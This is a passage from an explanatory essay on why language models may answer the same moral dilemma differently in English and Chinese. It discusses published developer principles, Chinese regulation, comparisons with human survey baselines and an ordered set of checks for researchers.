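The best reason for it is that models answer so many people. A popular model that favoured the daughter staying would give that answer to everyone who asked, whereas a newspaper columnist with the same view is one voice among many. OpenAI writes that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Hearing the disagreement is also useful to the daughter, because an argument she hadn't considered may give her a good reason to change her mind.

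"In proportion" is hard to define, though. Suppose 80% of English speakers and 40% of Chinese speakers think she may take the job. If the two groups count equally, 60% of people approve. If each person counts equally, with about 400 million native speakers of English and 1.3 billion of Chinese, the figure is (0.4 × 80 + 1.3 × 40) / 1.7, or about 49%. If the model reports only the opinion of people who speak the prompt's language, the figure is 80% in English and 40% in Chinese. Only the 60% and 80% figures would let a model say that most people approve.

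The most widely accepted moral position may also not be the one best supported by evidence. Surveys can measure how many people accept a position but not how well evidence supports it, so a developer who wanted a simple rule might rely on popularity alone. That would bring back the majority standard in a milder form.

Reporting people's views by culture can also mislead. Saying that Chinese tradition favours staying and Western culture favours leaving would misrepresent both the *Analects* and the many English families who would never leave a father in that state. Going by the figures for the switch case, two Chinese participants may be about as likely to disagree with each other as with an American. Organising the answer by reasons would be more accurate, and more useful to the Singaporean and the student. Some people think a paid carer can't replace a daughter, while others think a father's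 sincere wish for her to go releases her from staying. Neither reason is specific to one language, so the model can give the same report in both.

But the daughter asked for help with a decision, and an even-handed survey of opinion may not help her make it. OpenAI seems to accept this drawback for some personal questions. In one Model Spec example, a user asks whether to break up with a partner. The approved reply says that only the user can decide and asks when the user's feelings began to change, while a reply that simply says "yes" is marked as a violation. This approach works well for a choice about a romantic partner, but it is less satisfying for the daughter's decision because her father will bear much of the burden, so her own wishes aren't the only consideration.

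Another problem with the exception for human rights is that someone has to decide which questions are settled. A model might treat a duty to care for parents as settled when answering in Chinese but as open to debate when answering in English. Its answers would then differ as much as opposite verdicts would, even if it never gave a verdict in English.

A model can report disagreement and still fit its answer to the person. It could first establish the facts about the father's care, then explain what people who agree on those facts still dispute. If she asks for a verdict anyway, it could give one with its reasons. A change in the language of her message would not by itself justify a different verdict the next day.

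### What developers and regulators have published

In the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, language and culture mainly affect style. Infobae reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because the form of a reply should depend on each user's preferences, which vary by language, culture and person. The commitment to approach questions objectively remains. A reply to the Singaporean might therefore be more formal in Chinese, or refer to her father differently, but nothing in the reported changes supports giving her a different verdict.

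According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In the daughter's case, human agency and minimising harm can conflict, because helping her pursue her own goals may put her father at risk. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document, so the published principle is not evidence of what the model will tell her.

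OpenAI has asked the public about its principles and reports that participants largely agreed with its Model Spec, but the way it chose them limits what the answers can show about Chinese speakers. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them living in the United States. Participants could write their reasons in their native language, but they all had to be able to read English, which excluded most people in China.

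China's 2023 measures on generative AI require content to uphold the core socialist values. They also require providers to respect public morality and to prevent discrimination on grounds that include nationality, region and belief. The measures apply by territory, so a service in Beijing has to meet them even when a student writes in English, but a foreign service doesn't have to meet them when a Singaporean uses it at home in Chinese.

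A state-backed research academy issued the *Beijing AI Principles* in 2019 with universities and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles call for diversity, inclusiveness and harmony. Harmony need not mean agreement, since the *Analects* praises the person who seeks harmony without sameness. The principles are too general to settle whether a model should report several views or avoid answers that divide families, and a developer could cite harmony in favour of either.

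### Two human baselines for one model

Suppose a model accepts flipping the switch in 70% of its English runs and 50% of its Chinese runs, with 1,000 runs in each language. The table compares this 20-point gap with the gaps in two of the human studies described earlier. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each gap, assuming that all answers are independent.

| | English | Chinese | Gap | Interval |
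|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 16 to 24 |
| Random samples of Americans and Chinese | 81% | 52% | 29 points | 25 to 33 |
| British and Chinese students in Leicester | 76% | 64% | 12 points | −6 to 30 |

The model's gap between English and Chinese is nine points smaller than the gap in the random samples, which might lead a developer to conclude that it should adapt more to Chinese speakers. But the model's gap is eight points larger than the students', which might lead the developer to conclude that it exaggerates the cultural difference. The choice of baseline also affects which language seems to need more correction. The model is 11 points below the random samples in English and two below them in Chinese, but six points below the students in English and 14 below them in Chinese.

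Neither baseline can show whether the model's 20 points are too large. The Leicester interval is wide enough to include both that figure and the other study's 29. The random samples give a precise figure, but the Americans and the Chinese answered questions that didn't match. The students predicted what they themselves would do. If the developer asked the model whether flipping the switch was wrong, it would be comparing the model's answers with answers to other questions.

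A model's percentages also mean something different from a population's. When 70% of people accept the switch, most of them would probably give the same answer if asked again. When a model accepts it in 70% of runs, a single system is giving both answers, and how often it gives each depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Suppose the model gives its verdict as a single word and, at a temperature of 1, accepts the switch in 70% of English runs and 50% of Chinese runs. Halving the temperature raises the English rate to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, and leaves the Chinese rate at 50%. The change in temperature alone widens the gap from 20 points to 34, which is bigger than in either human study.

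### An order for the checks

A developer or researcher who finds that a model answers differently in English and Chinese can work through the following steps in order. Each step rules out an explanation that would make the results of later steps hard to interpret.

1. Measure the noise and check the translation. Run the case many times in each language, in several wordings. At rates of 70% and 50%, an English answer and a Chinese one contradict each other half the time, but two English answers already do so 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Raising the Chinese rate to 70% would therefore spare users few contradictions. Li and colleagues ran each case only once, with the temperature at zero, so their results can't show how often a model contradicts itself. They did repeat their experiment with Google Translate in place of language models and report a similar result, which makes it less likely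 that one translator's habits explain it. Bilingual readers should still check the key word. The daughter's "wrong" could become *bu daode* or even *bu xiao* (不孝, unfilial), and a model could call her decision unfilial without thinking that she should stay.

2. Vary the input language and the reasoning language separately, without telling the model to be a native speaker of either. Then read the reasoning. When Li and colleagues kept the language of the case fixed, changing the reasoning language flipped 19% of verdicts overall, but only 3% in the quarter of cases where the model's two answers were most alike. Some of that is inevitable, since an explanation of why an act is wrong has to differ from an explanation of why it isn't. But the texts may also show where the reasoning diverged, for example if only the Chinese answer mentions what the father gave up to pay for his daughter's education.

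3. Compare the model with people who answered the same wording. They should get the exact text that the model got and the same question, and the researcher should record where they live and which languages they grew up with. For the daughter's case, that means asking people in Singapore as well as on the mainland. Some of them should be bilinguals, assigned to a language at random.

4. Find out whether the facts or the values differ. Ask the people and the model what they assumed about the carer, the father's real wishes and the cost of flights home, then write those facts into the case and run it again. If the model's verdicts converge, the two versions had probably suggested different facts, and the remedy is for the model to ask about them. If they don't converge, try cases that state the person's values, like those of Lee and colleagues. A model that can't follow stated values in Chinese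 has a problem with comprehension, which a developer should fix before worrying about whose morals it has learned.

5. Apply a standard chosen before the results came in, since otherwise a developer can pick whichever one the model happens to pass. For the switch, the choice changes the result in an unexpected way. The gap between 70% and 50% fails a requirement to give one verdict in both languages, and a bare yes or no fails a requirement to report the disagreement. Yet in both human studies, most Chinese participants as well as most English speakers favoured flipping the switch. A model that said yes every time in both languages would therefore satisfy the majority standard and the one-verdict standard together, and would still look badly misaligned to anyone who compared its percentages with people's.
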